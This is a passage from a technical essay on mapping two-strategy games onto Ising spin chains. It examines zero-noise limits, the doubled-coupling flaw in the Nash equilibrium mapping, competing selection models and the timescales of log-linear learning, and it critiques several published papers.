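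m = sinh(βh) / √(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ)).

In a game, a spin of +1 stands for the first strategy and −1 for the second. The average spin m, called the game magnetisation, is the share of players using the first strategy minus the share using the second.

At infinite temperature (β = 0) the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 1, so m is 0. At zero temperature the chain settles into the arrangement with the lowest energy. The energy per spin is −J − h if all spins are +1, −J + h if all are −1, and J if they alternate. Apart from exact ties, there are two cases:

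- If J is positive, or if J is negative and |h| is greater than 2|J|, all spins take the sign of the field, and m tends to +1 or −1.
- If J is negative and |h| is less than 2|J|, the spins alternate, and m tends to 0.

The chain has no phase transition at any temperature above zero and has only one long-run distribution. Its magnetisation varies smoothly with J, h and β.

### From payoffs to coupling and field

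Suppose the first strategy earns A against itself and B against the second, and the second earns C against the first and D against itself. Galam and Walliser (2009), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, showed that such payoffs always have the form

payoff = K + hs + Jss′ + ks′,

where s is the player's own strategy and s′ is the opponent's. K is the mean of the four cells, and the other numbers are

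h = (A − C + B − D)/4, J = (A − C − B + D)/4, k = (A + C − B − D)/4.

A player who switches from the second strategy to the first gains 2h + 2Js′. The average gain against an opponent who plays uniformly is 2h, and J measures how much the gain depends on the opponent's strategy. Subtracting each column's mean from the payoff matrix removes K and ks′, which don't affect best replies. The remaining payoff, hs + Jss′, has the form of a spin's energy with the sign reversed.

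Galam and Walliser compared games to a system of two spins. Sarkar and Benjamin (2018), in *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*, put the same h and J into the formula for the infinite chain. Later papers call this the Nash equilibrium mapping.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, h is (3 − 5 + 0 − 1)/4 = −0.75 and J is (3 − 5 − 0 + 1)/4 = −0.25. The magnetisation is therefore

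m = −sinh(0.75β) / √(sinh²(0.75β) + exp(β)).

At infinite temperature m is 0, and half the players cooperate. As β grows, sinh²(0.75β) behaves like exp(1.5β)/4, which grows faster than exp(β), so m tends to −1, where everyone defects. The share of cooperators is 28% at β = 1, 14% at β = 3 and 0.7% at β = 10.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3, J is 1 and h is −0.5. The coupling J is positive, so the sign of the field h alone determines the zero-noise limit. Here h is negative, so everyone hunts hare. In all coordination games of this kind, the field has the sign of the first strategy's advantage against uniform play, so the chain selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, as log-linear learning does.

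If J is zero, neighbours don't influence each other and m = tanh(βh), the logit rule for a fixed payoff gap of 2h. *Game susceptibility, Correlation and Payoff capacity as a measure of Cooperative behaviour* (Benjamin and Tah, 2024) studies such a case, a public goods game in which the gain from contributing is the same whatever the other player does.

### The neighbours' influence counts twice

The mapping has a flaw that can change its zero-noise limit. In the chain, each spin appears in two coupling terms but only one field term. Switching to the first strategy therefore lowers the energy by 2h + 2J(s_left + s_right), where s_left and s_right are the neighbours' strategies. But a player who plays the game once with each neighbour would gain 4h + 2J(s_left + s_right) by switching, so the chain gives the coupling twice its proper weight relative to the field.

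Tah (2026), in *Decoherence-controlled collective criticality in a two-dimensional quantum Stag Hunt*, obtains the correct weights by starting from the potential of a single pair, Jss′ + h(s + s′), in which the field counts once for every link. Each player in a chain has two links, so the field in the formula for m should be 2h instead of h.

The correction can change the zero-noise limit only when the coupling is negative, because with positive coupling only the sign of h matters. With negative coupling, the game has a dominant strategy exactly when |h| is greater than |J|. Under the corrected field of 2h, the spins all take the dominant strategy under the same condition. Under the original field of h, they do so only if |h| is greater than 2|J|. When |h| is between |J| and 2|J|, the original mapping therefore has half the players using the other strategy, even though the game has a dominant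 one.

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas fall in this range. Sarkar and Benjamin lower the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 0.5 and find that about 35% of players cooperate, which they take as a sign that cooperation emerges in a large population. In this game h is −0.625 and J is −0.375. Their formula gives 35% cooperation at β = 1, 37% at β = 5 and 43% at β = 10, and the share tends to 50% as the temperature goes to zero. Each cooperator in the alternating pattern would gain by defecting, so the limit is not a Nash equilibrium. With the field doubled, cooperation is below 1% at β = 5 and vanishes in the zero-temperature limit.

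The same flaw helps explain a strange result in Benjamin and Dash's paper, that a higher temptation payoff (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) leads more players to cooperate. Under the original mapping, raising this payoff from 5 to 5.5 at β = 10 increases the share of cooperators from 0.7% to 6.6%. The higher payoff strengthens both the field towards defection and the negative coupling, but the coupling counts double. Once the temptation payoff exceeds 6, cooperators and defectors alternate along the chain in the zero-noise limit.

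With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, |h| is 0.75, which exceeds 2|J| at 0.5, so the original mapping reaches universal defection. It does not do so for every choice of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

### Payoff levels after the column shift

Subtracting the column means preserves the Nash equilibrium but changes the players' payoffs. In the shifted Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff is −1 under mutual cooperation and 0.5 under mutual defection. Both players now do better at the equilibrium than they would by cooperating, so the game is no longer a dilemma. Galam and Walliser prove that this holds for any game whose payoff is only hs + Jss′ and whose only equilibrium is mutual defection.

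The loss matters when one calculates an average payoff from the mapping. Benjamin and Tah do this with a ring of only two spins. Each spin is then both the left and the right neighbour of the other, so the coupling term appears twice:

1. The profile in which both play the first strategy has weight exp(2β(J + h)), the profile in which both play the second has weight exp(2β(J − h)), and each of the two mismatches has weight exp(−2βJ).
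2. Let ζ be the sum of the four weights. The average payoff per player is half the derivative of ln ζ with respect to β:

   [(J + h)exp(2β(J + h)) + (J − h)exp(2β(J − h)) − 2J exp(−2βJ)] / ζ.

3. At β = 0 all the exponentials are 1 and the terms in the numerator cancel. The average payoff is therefore 0 in every game, instead of the mean of the four cells.
4. If everyone plays the second strategy as β goes to infinity, the average payoff tends to J − h = (D − B)/2, instead of D.

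In terms of the original payoffs, the second exponent is β(D − B). Benjamin and Tah print −β(B + D), which appears to be a slip, since their J and h give D − B. The two expressions agree in their Hawk-Dove game, where D is 0.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula shows payoffs moving in the wrong direction:

| β | Share cooperating | Average payoff in the original game | Two-spin formula |
|---|---|---|---|
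| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.79 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| infinite | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

As the temperature falls, players earn less in the original game but more according to the two-spin formula. Benjamin and Tah acknowledge that their formula describes transformed payoffs, and they apply the same transformation in the simulations they compare it with. The formula and simulations can therefore agree without either giving the average payoff of the original game.

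It is easy to recover the original payoffs. Averaging Galam and Walliser's expression over the chain gives

average payoff = K + (h + k)m + Jc,

where c is the average product of two neighbouring spins and h + k equals (A − D)/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 2.25 + m − 0.25c. When everyone defects, m is −1 and c is 1, so the average payoff is 1, as it should be. The second and third columns of the table come from the chain's formulas for m and c.

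The lost term ks′ belongs in this calculation but not in the chain's energy. Galam and Walliser call it "altruistic" because it depends only on the other player's strategy. Adding every player's term to the energy would change the field to h + k, which is +1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the chain would settle into universal cooperation. It would then maximise the players' total payoff instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

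### Chicken, where magnetisation is zero at both ends

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 3, and the one who swerves loses 3. If both go straight they crash and lose 4 each, and if both swerve they get nothing:

| | Opponent goes straight | Opponent swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player goes straight** | −4 | 3 |
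| **Player swerves** | −3 | 0 |

Sarkar and Benjamin treat this as the same game as Hawk-Dove, in which two animals compete for a resource. Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, so the game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 3/4, and both strategies then earn −2.25 on average.

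With going straight as the first strategy, J is −1 and h is 0.5. The magnetisation is

m = sinh(0.5β) / √(sinh²(0.5β) + exp(4β)).

At infinite temperature, m is 0 because every driver chooses at random. As β goes to infinity, m again tends to 0, because the denominator grows like exp(2β) and the numerator only like exp(0.5β)/2. In this limit, though, each driver does the opposite of both neighbours, so those who go straight alternate with those who swerve.

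This pattern is a Nash equilibrium of the chain. A driver going straight has two swerving neighbours and earns 3 from each, but would earn nothing by swerving. A swerving driver loses 3 to each neighbour and would lose 4 to each by going straight.

Between the two limits, the strategy shares hardly move:

| β | Share going straight | Neighbour correlation | Average payoff in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
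| 0 | 50% | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 53.5% | −0.73 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 51.1% | −0.94 | −0.10 |
| infinite | 50% | −1 | 0 |

The share going straight never exceeds about 54.6%. Doubling the field raises this peak to about 59% but leaves both limits unchanged. Someone who saw only the magnetisation might underestimate the effect of cooling, which takes the drivers from frequent crashes to none.

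The average payoff is −1 under uniform play, the mean of the four cells, and 0 in the alternating pattern, where every meeting gives one driver 3 and the other −3. A well-mixed population would do worse than either as the temperature falls, because its single QRE approaches the mixed equilibrium, in which 3/4 of drivers go straight, the magnetisation is 0.5 and the average payoff is −2.25. Drivers in a chain can adapt to their neighbours because they always face the same two, while drivers in a well-mixed population cannot arrange to meet only their opposites.

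The shifted payoffs would hide part of this. They give 0 for uniform play and 1 for alternation, each too high by 1, but they also give 0 for the mixed equilibrium. This happens in every two-strategy game with a symmetric mixed equilibrium, because the two strategies earn the same there and their shifted payoffs always add to zero.

When the prize is half the cost of a crash, here 2, h is 0 and the majority changes from swerving to going straight. Sarkar and Benjamin call this a phase transition, but the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero, and a chain at positive temperature cannot have a phase transition.

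### Five thermodynamic indicators

Benjamin and Tah describe a population using five quantities from the physics of magnets: game magnetisation, average payoff, susceptibility, correlation and payoff capacity. They do this partly to compare the mapping with rival models.

Susceptibility is the rate at which the magnetisation changes with a payoff, which for the prize r in Chicken is ∂m/∂r. Benjamin and Dash use this derivative directly. It goes to zero at infinite temperature, because players ignore payoffs, and at zero temperature, because a small change in the prize does not alter the pattern. Benjamin and Tah divide the derivative by β. Since m is about βh when β is small, and h rises by 1/2 for each unit of r, their version tends to 1/2 at infinite temperature. It still goes to zero at zero temperature, so only their version distinguishes the two limits in Chicken.

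The papers also disagree about what the sign of the susceptibility means. If going straight is the first strategy, a positive susceptibility to the prize means that a larger prize makes more drivers go straight. Benjamin and Dash likewise interpret the equivalent result in Hawk-Dove as a move towards Hawk, but Benjamin and Tah interpret it as a move towards Dove, which contradicts their labelling of the strategies.

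The correlation c_j is the average product of two spins that are j places apart:

c_j = m² + (1 − m²)(λ_−/λ_+)^j.

The correlation between the strategies of two players a distance j apart is 0 at infinite temperature, because players choose independently. At zero temperature, it is 1 at every distance if everyone plays the same strategy. In Chicken, it is −1 when j is odd and +1 when j is even, because strategies alternate along the chain.

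Payoff capacity corresponds to the specific heat of a magnet, which measures how energy changes with temperature. Benjamin and Tah divide out a factor of β² and define it as the derivative of the average shifted payoff with respect to β. For the two-spin ring this equals half the variance of the players' total shifted payoff. In Chicken it is 2.25 at infinite temperature, where all four profiles are equally likely, and 0 at zero temperature, where the total no longer varies. (Benjamin and Tah's formula for Hawk-Dove would give 4.5, because it omits the factor of one half in their definition.)

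| Indicator in Chicken | Infinite noise | Zero noise |
|---|---|---|
| Game magnetisation | 0 | 0 |
| Susceptibility to the prize | 0 | 0 |
| Susceptibility divided by β | 1/2 | 0 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0 | −1 |
| Average payoff in the original game | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff capacity | 2.25 | 0 |

Payoff capacity distinguishes the two temperature limits, but it is a poor guide to payoffs. A variance cannot be negative, so payoff capacity always implies that players earn more as the temperature falls, even though they earn less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also cannot identify the equilibrium, because it goes to zero at zero temperature whether the players all cooperate, all defect or alternate. The neighbour correlation and the average payoff in the original game are more informative, especially alongside the magnetisation.

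The infinite chain can also have zero magnetisation at every positive temperature. This happens in Wang's coordination game, where players lose 1 if their choices differ, so h is 0 and J is 0.5. The well-mixed population, by contrast, has additional QRE once β exceeds 2. Although the chain's magnetisation stays at zero, the correlation between neighbours is tanh(β/2), which rises from 0 to 1 as the chain cools. The players form longer and longer blocks that agree on a strategy, and the average payoff rises from −0.5 to 0. The susceptibility to the field, even after division by β, is exp(β), which grows without limit. At low temperatures, a very small advantage for either strategy therefore tips almost the whole population towards it.

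## The zero-noise limit as a test of population models

A model of self-interested players should produce a Nash equilibrium when the noise vanishes. Ralegankar (2018), in *Understanding Emergence of Cooperation using tools from Thermodynamics*, recommends this limit as a quick check on models that treat a game as a magnet. The check needs only the model's formula and the payoff matrix. Logit QRE pass it by the convergence theorem. Physicists have proposed three spin-chain models of the same games, and whether these pass depends on the game and the quantity examined.

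### One player's payoff or everyone's

In *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, Adami and Hintze (2017) placed players on a ring and let each play a public goods game with both neighbours. A cooperator pays 1 into a pot and a defector pays nothing. The pot is multiplied by r and split equally among the three players. If N_C of the two neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns r(N_C + 1)/3 − 1 and a defector earns rN_C/3. Cooperating therefore changes a player's payoff by r/3 − 1, whatever the neighbours do, so defection is dominant when r is below 3 and cooperation when r is above 3.

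A contribution also adds r/3 to each neighbour's payoff, so it changes the total payoff by r − 1. The population as a whole gains from cooperation whenever r exceeds 1.

Adami and Hintze calculated the magnetisation (cooperators minus defectors, as shares) in two ways. When the energy is minus the total payoff of the ring, they obtained

m = tanh(β(r − 1)/2).

When the energy is minus the payoff of a single player in the middle of a group of three, they obtained

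m = tanh(β(r/3 − 1)/2).

At zero temperature, the first formula switches from universal defection to universal cooperation at r = 1, and the second does so at r = 3. The first formula fails the test for multipliers between 1 and 3, because it maximises the total payoff and so predicts cooperation even though every player would gain by defecting. Adami and Hintze reject it as a model of individual selection, but note that one would expect this result if selection acted on groups.

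They then simulated 1,024 players over 2 million updates, with 100 runs for each value of r. The majority changed from defectors to cooperators at r = 3, and the simulated shares closely matched the one-player formula at three noise levels. Ralegankar finds this match surprising, because the one-player calculation ignores the neighbours' own interests. In this game, however, the match is guaranteed. The payoff gap is r/3 − 1 in every situation, so a player who updates by the logit rule cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(r/3 − 1))), which is the one-player formula in another form. (The adoption rule printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would favour the worse strategy, but the results suggest that the program had the right one.)

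The one-player calculation weights each of the eight profiles of three players by the middle player's payoff, so the neighbours cooperate whenever that helps the middle player. This doesn't affect the magnetisation, because the neighbours' factors cancel. But at r = 2 and zero temperature, the middle player defects between two cooperators and earns 4/3, whereas it would earn nothing if everyone defected.

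The neighbours matter more when Adami and Hintze let players punish defectors. A defector pays a fine of ε if both neighbours punish and ε/2 if only one does. With ε = 1, their formula puts the switch to cooperation at r = 2.26 for β = 5, the noise level they simulated. As the temperature goes to zero, the switch moves back to r = 3, as if there were no fine, because neighbours who act in the middle player's interest never punish. The zero-noise limit of the formula therefore misses a Nash equilibrium at r = 2 in which everyone cooperates and punishes, since defecting would save a player 1/3 but incur a fine of 1.

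### Two errors that cancel

Adami and Hintze also gave a formula for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. The payoffs are b − c for mutual cooperation, −c for a lone cooperator, b for a lone defector and 0 for mutual defection. Their magnetisation is −tanh(β(b − c)/2), which tends to −1 at zero temperature, the correct result of universal defection.

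Ralegankar found two errors behind this result. The calculation adds up all players' payoffs, and it uses payoff as energy without reversing the sign. At zero temperature the chain therefore settles into the state with the lowest total payoff. In this game that state is universal defection, which is also the Nash equilibrium, so the formula passes the test by accident.

Sarkar and Benjamin had exposed the problem by varying the cost c. When c is close to zero, players should be nearly indifferent, but Adami and Hintze's formula has most of them defecting. When c is close to b, defecting brings a large gain, but the formula has almost half of them cooperating. The logit rule and the Nash equilibrium mapping both give −tanh(βc/2). With b = 5, c = 0.1 and β = 1, logit players cooperate 47.5% of the time, while Adami and Hintze's formula gives 0.7%. With c = 4.9, the two figures are swapped.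 But for any cost strictly between 0 and b, both formulas have the same zero-noise limit, so the test cannot distinguish them.

*Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit* (Benjamin and Sarkar, 2019) applies the same method to a game in which the test does detect the errors. Two players can each provide a public good or free-ride. With a reward g and a cost c, they earn 2g each if both provide and nothing if neither does. If only one provides, the provider earns g − c/2 and the free rider earns g + c/2. Providing is dominant when g is greater than c/2. Adami and Hintze's method gives −tanh(βg), which predicts free riding for every positive reward and does not depend on the cost. Correcting the sign gives tanh(βg), which predicts that everyone provides. That is right only when g is above c/2, so the sum over all players is a separate error.

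### Payoffs as well as strategies

Later papers correct the sign and compare three models. As before, the first strategy earns A against itself and B against the second, and the second earns C against the first and D against itself.

- The Nash equilibrium mapping uses the Ising chain with the coupling J and field h described earlier.
- Aggregate selection, originally called Hamiltonian dynamics, gives each state of the ring a weight of exp(β × the total payoff).
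- Darwinian selection, originally called Darwinian evolution, considers one player and one neighbour, and gives each of their four profiles a weight of exp(β × the player's own payoff).

Benjamin and Tah introduced the newer names because neither of the renamed models contains any dynamics or evolution.

For Darwinian selection, let Z = exp(βA) + exp(βB) + exp(βC) + exp(βD). The published formulas are

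m = [exp(βA) + exp(βB) − exp(βC) − exp(βD)] / Z,

average payoff = [A exp(βA) + B exp(βB) + C exp(βC) + D exp(βD)] / Z.

For aggregate selection, Benjamin and Tah give formulas only for games in which A + D = B + C:

m = tanh(β(A − D)/2),

average payoff = [A exp(βA) + D exp(βD)] / [exp(βA) + exp(βD)].

They state that other games require numerical methods, but the transfer matrix gives an exact answer for any payoffs:

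m = [exp(βA) − exp(βD)] / √([exp(βA) − exp(βD)]² + 4 exp(β(B + C))).

The game with A = 2, B = −1, C = 3 and D = 0 is Adami and Hintze's Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. It is also Benjamin and Sarkar's public goods game with a reward of 1 and a cost of 4. The second strategy, defection, is dominant, so everyone earns 0 at the Nash equilibrium.

| Model | Zero-noise magnetisation | Zero-noise average payoff | Infinite-noise average payoff |
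|---|---|---|---|
| Logit play | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nash equilibrium mapping | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Darwinian selection | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Aggregate selection | +1 | 2 | 1 |

Every model except aggregate selection gives the right strategies at zero noise, but only logit play also gives the right average payoff.

In this game a cooperator loses 1 and gives the partner 3, so the average payoff in any population must be twice the share of cooperators. Darwinian selection breaks this rule because it has everyone defecting and earning 3, when no population can average more than 2. Ralegankar makes the same objection for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, since a player can earn the temptation payoff only from a neighbour who cooperates, and nobody cooperates at the equilibrium. The logit rule avoids the problem because a player's choice doesn't affect what the neighbour is expected to do.

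Under aggregate selection, everyone cooperates and earns 2, which obeys the rule. Its formulas correctly describe players who maximise the total payoff. Failing the test therefore rules it out as a model of self-interest, but it can still model a population that acts for the common good.

The mapping gives 0.5, which is a payoff in the shifted matrix. Restoring the terms that the shift removed gives the correct value of 0. Restoring them also changes the infinite-noise payoff from 0 to 1, the mean of the four cells.

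Darwinian selection always passes the test on strategies when a game has a dominant strategy. At zero temperature it selects the largest number in the payoff matrix, which is always in the dominant strategy's row. It may fail in other games. In Chicken with payoffs −4, 3, −3 and 0, the largest number is 3, for going straight while the other driver swerves. Every driver in the model therefore goes straight, and they would all crash.

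Aggregate selection fails in Chicken too. The total payoff reaches its maximum of zero whenever no two neighbours both go straight. The model gives equal probability to the many arrangements that meet this condition, so m tends to −1/√5 and about 28% of drivers go straight. Some drivers then swerve even though both their neighbours also swerve, and would gain 3 from each neighbour by going straight.

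When a game has several equilibria, models can pass the test and still lead to different ones. The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3 has Nash equilibria at stag and hare. Darwinian selection leads to stag because 4 is the largest payoff, while the mapping leads to hare.

### What the comparisons with simulations can show

*Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution* (2021) compares Nash equilibrium mapping, aggregate selection and Darwinian selection with simulations of two games, Hawk-Dove and public goods. It reports that the mapping agrees with the simulations on magnetisation and average payoff, while aggregate selection fails. Darwinian selection gives a "false positive" because it has the right magnetisation when A + D = B + C but the wrong average payoff. Benjamin and Tah extended the comparison to susceptibility, correlation and payoff capacity, using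 1,000 players and a million updates. They concluded that the mapping is the only reliable analytical model of the three.

The public goods game provides little support for that conclusion. When A + D = B + C, the coupling J is zero. The mapping, Darwinian selection and the logit rule then all give the same magnetisation at every temperature, so any simulation of logit players has to agree with all three.

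The comparison of payoff capacity was also uneven, because Benjamin and Tah used the shifted payoffs for that simulation and the mapping but the original payoffs for aggregate and Darwinian selection. Payoff capacity is the variance of the population's total payoff divided by the number of players. In the game with payoffs 2, −1, 3 and 0, which model looks right depends on the matrix used. At infinite noise, payoff capacity is 0.25 with the shifted payoffs, which agrees with the mapping, and 1 with the original payoffs, which agrees with aggregate selection. Darwinian selection gives 2.5, the variance of a single player's payoff.

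Hawk-Dove is a better test because its coupling is not zero. However, the mapping has zero magnetisation at both limits in this game, and its shares vary little in between. One can calculate exactly what a simulation should find if each player responds to one neighbour by the logit rule, which is how Benjamin and Tah describe the interaction. Let p_1 be the probability of choosing the first strategy when the neighbour uses the first, and p_2 the probability when the neighbour uses the second. In the long run the share x of the first strategy must satisfy x = xp_1 + (1 − x)p_2, so

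x = p_2 / (1 − p_1 + p_2).

In the Chicken game above, which is Hawk-Dove with a prize of 3 and an injury cost of 4, this gives 56.6% going straight at β = 1, while the mapping gives 53.5%. Both figures tend to 50% as the temperature approaches zero or infinity. Benjamin and Tah say that the mapping and simulation results for Hawk-Dove follow a very similar trend, which is compatible with a gap of three percentage points.

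### A simulation rule that does not depend on temperature

Benjamin and Tah's description of their simulation contains a further problem. A randomly chosen player calculates the energy change ΔE from switching strategy, which is minus the gain in payoff. The player then switches if

1/(exp(βΔE) + 1) > 0.5,

and otherwise stays. For any β above zero, this condition holds exactly when ΔE is negative. A player who follows the rule always switches to a better strategy and never makes a mistake, whether β is 0.1 or 10. At β = 0 the expression equals 0.5 and nobody ever switches, so the players keep their random starting strategies.

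The stated rule therefore has no adjustable noise. But the published simulation results vary with β, so the program probably compares the expression with a random number between 0 and 1 instead of 0.5, which would make it the logit rule. Anyone who rebuilt the simulation from the description alone would get zero-noise behaviour at every positive β and could not use it to check a formula at intermediate temperatures.

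### Testing the interaction term

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 0.5 tests how a model treats interactions. Defection is dominant, but the mapping's magnetisation tends to 0 as the temperature falls to zero, so half the players cooperate. This happens because the coupling counts double relative to the field, as the previous section showed. The players' payoffs show why it does and which games are affected.

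In the mapping, the energy of the ring is minus the sum of all players' shifted payoffs, where each player plays once against the neighbour on the right. The mapping is therefore equivalent to aggregate selection on the shifted matrix, so substituting the shifted payoffs into the general formula for aggregate selection gives the mapping's exact magnetisation. Shifting the columns removes only part of each player's effect on others.

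Let G_C = C − A be the gain from defecting against a cooperator (temptation minus reward), and G_D = D − B the gain from defecting against a defector (punishment minus sucker's payoff). In the shifted matrix, a defector earns G_C/2 against a cooperator and G_D/2 against a defector, while a cooperator earns −G_C/2 and −G_D/2. Suppose everyone defects and one player switches to cooperation.

1. The player's own payoff changes from G_D/2 to −G_D/2, a loss of G_D.
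2. The neighbour on the left now plays against a cooperator instead of a defector, so that neighbour's payoff rises from G_D/2 to G_C/2, a gain of (G_C − G_D)/2.
3. The total rises, and the energy falls, if (G_C − G_D)/2 is greater than G_D. This is the case when G_C > 3G_D.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the mapping therefore fails the test whenever the difference between temptation and reward is more than three times the difference between punishment and the sucker's payoff. With a reward of 3, a sucker's payoff of 0 and a temptation of 5, it fails for any punishment payoff below 2/3. If the punishment payoff is 0.5, for example, the player who switches loses 0.5 and the neighbour gains 0.75. The energy falls by 0.25 although the player is worse off. If minus the energy were a potential function, the energy would have risen by 0.5, the player's own loss.

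Neither of the games in the published comparisons could have revealed this failure. In the public goods game the two gains are equal, so the mapping always selects the dominant strategy. Hawk-Dove has no dominant strategy, and the alternating pattern that the mapping predicts there is a Nash equilibrium. Benjamin and Tah leave the Prisoner's Dilemma to future work, but the formula for players who respond to one neighbour shows what a simulation with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 0.5 should find:

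| β | Cooperators, mapping | Cooperators, logit response to one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 37% | 7% |
| 10 | 43% | 0.7% |
| infinite | 50% | 0 |

The two models are fairly close at β = 1, where a noisy simulation might not distinguish them, but they differ by more than 40 percentage points at β = 10.

Noise could explain a minority of cooperators at positive temperature, but not half the population cooperating at zero temperature. That result also conflicts with the stated purpose of the mapping. Benjamin and Dash write that their sole aim is to leave the Nash equilibrium unchanged, and Benjamin and Tah describe the noiseless system as being at Nash equilibrium. The error comes from adding the players' payoffs together to form one energy after the column shift, not from the shift itself.

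Ralegankar applied the zero-noise test to the mapping and concluded that it passes for both strategies and payoffs. But the argument requires J to be positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and J is −0.25 even with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Ralegankar also claims that the mapping is equivalent to using the game's potential function, but the coupling term in the essay's potential is twice as large as it should be, the same error as in the mapping. With a punishment payoff of 0.5, this function rises by 0.25 when one player abandons mutual defection, although that player loses 0.5. With the correct coupling, it falls by 0.5, which matches the player's loss.

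## Population size, time and noise: the order of the limits

When the number of players or the length of time also goes to infinity, the result of taking the noise to zero can depend on which limit comes first. In log-linear learning, as described earlier, the population is fixed, and the noise goes to zero only after play has reached its long-run distribution. Models that start from an infinite population can reach a different state.

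### An infinite population keeps its starting convention

Suppose that players in a well-mixed population earn 1 when their choices match and 0 otherwise. If a share p uses the first strategy, that strategy earns p and the other earns 1 − p, so a logit QRE must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))).

This is Wang's coordination game with 1 added to every payoff, so p = 1/2 is the only solution up to β = 2, and there are three solutions above that. A small majority for one strategy produces a response β/2 times as large, so the majority shrinks when β is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. The two outer solutions are about 0.25 and 0.75 at β = 2.2, and 0.07 and 0.93 at β = 3. They tend to 0 and 1 as the temperature goes to zero.

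Physicists call this a mean-field transition, because each player responds to the average of all the others. Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2021), in *Ising Game on Graphs*, show that the QRE of a large population in which everyone interacts with everyone satisfy the standard equation for a mean-field magnet, m = tanh(β(h + Jm)). Here h and J are the field and coupling from the previous sections. When h is zero the transition comes at βJ = 1, and in the matching game J is 1/2. When the game favours one strategy, the extra solutions appear only if |h|/J is smaller than

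√(1 − 1/(βJ)) − artanh(√(1 − 1/(βJ)))/(βJ).

In the stag hunt, |h|/J is 1/2, so the formula gives a threshold of β ≈ 3.59, the value at which the second curve of QRE appeared earlier. The transition also occurs with normal payoff shocks. The matching game then has three QRE once the standard deviation of the shocks falls below about 0.56, compared with 0.64 for logit shocks.

In an infinite well-mixed population the random choices of individuals average out, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains, and the share follows a deterministic equation. If players revise at a constant rate,

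dp/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))) − p.

Above β = 2, a population that starts with p above 1/2 moves to the upper solution, and one that starts below 1/2 moves to the lower. If the noise then goes to zero, everyone ends up using whichever strategy began with a majority. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) proves more generally that the QRE close to a strict Nash equilibrium is stable under this kind of dynamic once the noise is low enough. With enough noise, the population converges to a single QRE from every starting point. *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2010) finds a similar pattern for logit players spread in space. There is one uniform solution below a critical β and three above it, and the outer two are stable.

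### A finite population moves between conventions

With a finite number of players N, log-linear learning has only one long-run distribution. The two strategies in the matching game are symmetric, so each has an expected share of exactly 1/2 at every temperature. But at low temperature the population is rarely split evenly. It stays close to one convention for a long time, then crosses to the other.

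If k players depart from a convention, the potential falls by k(N − k)/(N − 1). The fall is greatest when the population is evenly split, where it is about N/4. This is the barrier between the conventions, the least loss of potential that the process must accept to get across. For a fixed population, the waiting time grows roughly like exp(β × barrier) as β increases. Since only one player revises at a time, one can calculate the average wait exactly. For 20 players who all start with the first strategy, the average number of revisions before all 20 use the second is:

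| β | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 30 million |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The wait also grows exponentially with the population. At β = 3 each player revises about 230 times on average before a population of 20 crosses, roughly 6,000 times in a population of 50, 2 million times in a population of 100, and 10⁵¹ times in a population of 1,000. (These waits are shorter than exp(βN/4) because there are far more ways to split a population evenly than to have everyone agree, which makes the middle easier to reach at moderate temperatures.)

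The order of the time and population limits therefore matters. If time goes to infinity first, the share of the first strategy averages 1/2 however low the temperature. If the population goes to infinity first, the share tends to 0 or 1 as the temperature falls to zero, depending on the starting point. The average payoff tends to 1 either way, because the players nearly always match.

### What a cold simulation shows

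Simulations at low temperature can easily mislead. Runs of a million updates are typical in the spin-chain literature, but with 20 players at β = 5, only about 3% of such runs would leave their starting convention. Someone who started every run with everyone playing the first strategy would conclude that the model selects that strategy.

The same can happen when only one equilibrium is stochastically stable. In the ten-player stag hunt, the mistakes needed to leave all stag lose a total payoff of 1.67, compared with 11.67 for all hare. At low temperatures, each extra unit of β therefore multiplies the expected wait at stag by about 5 and the wait at hare by more than 100,000. Hare is the stochastically stable state, but a cold enough population that starts at stag will still be there when the simulation ends. Starting runs from each equilibrium is a simple precaution, because runs that finish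 in different places have not reached the long-run distribution.

For some games there are guarantees on how long is long enough. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first such bound for log-linear learning in general potential games. They assume N players with A strategies each, where A is at least 4, and a potential scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest potential and the next highest. If β is at least about ln(4A^N/ε) divided by the larger of ε/2 and Δ, the expected potential is within ε of its maximum after

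(25N²A⁵/16π²) × exp(4β) × [ln ln A^N + ln β + 2 ln(4/ε)]

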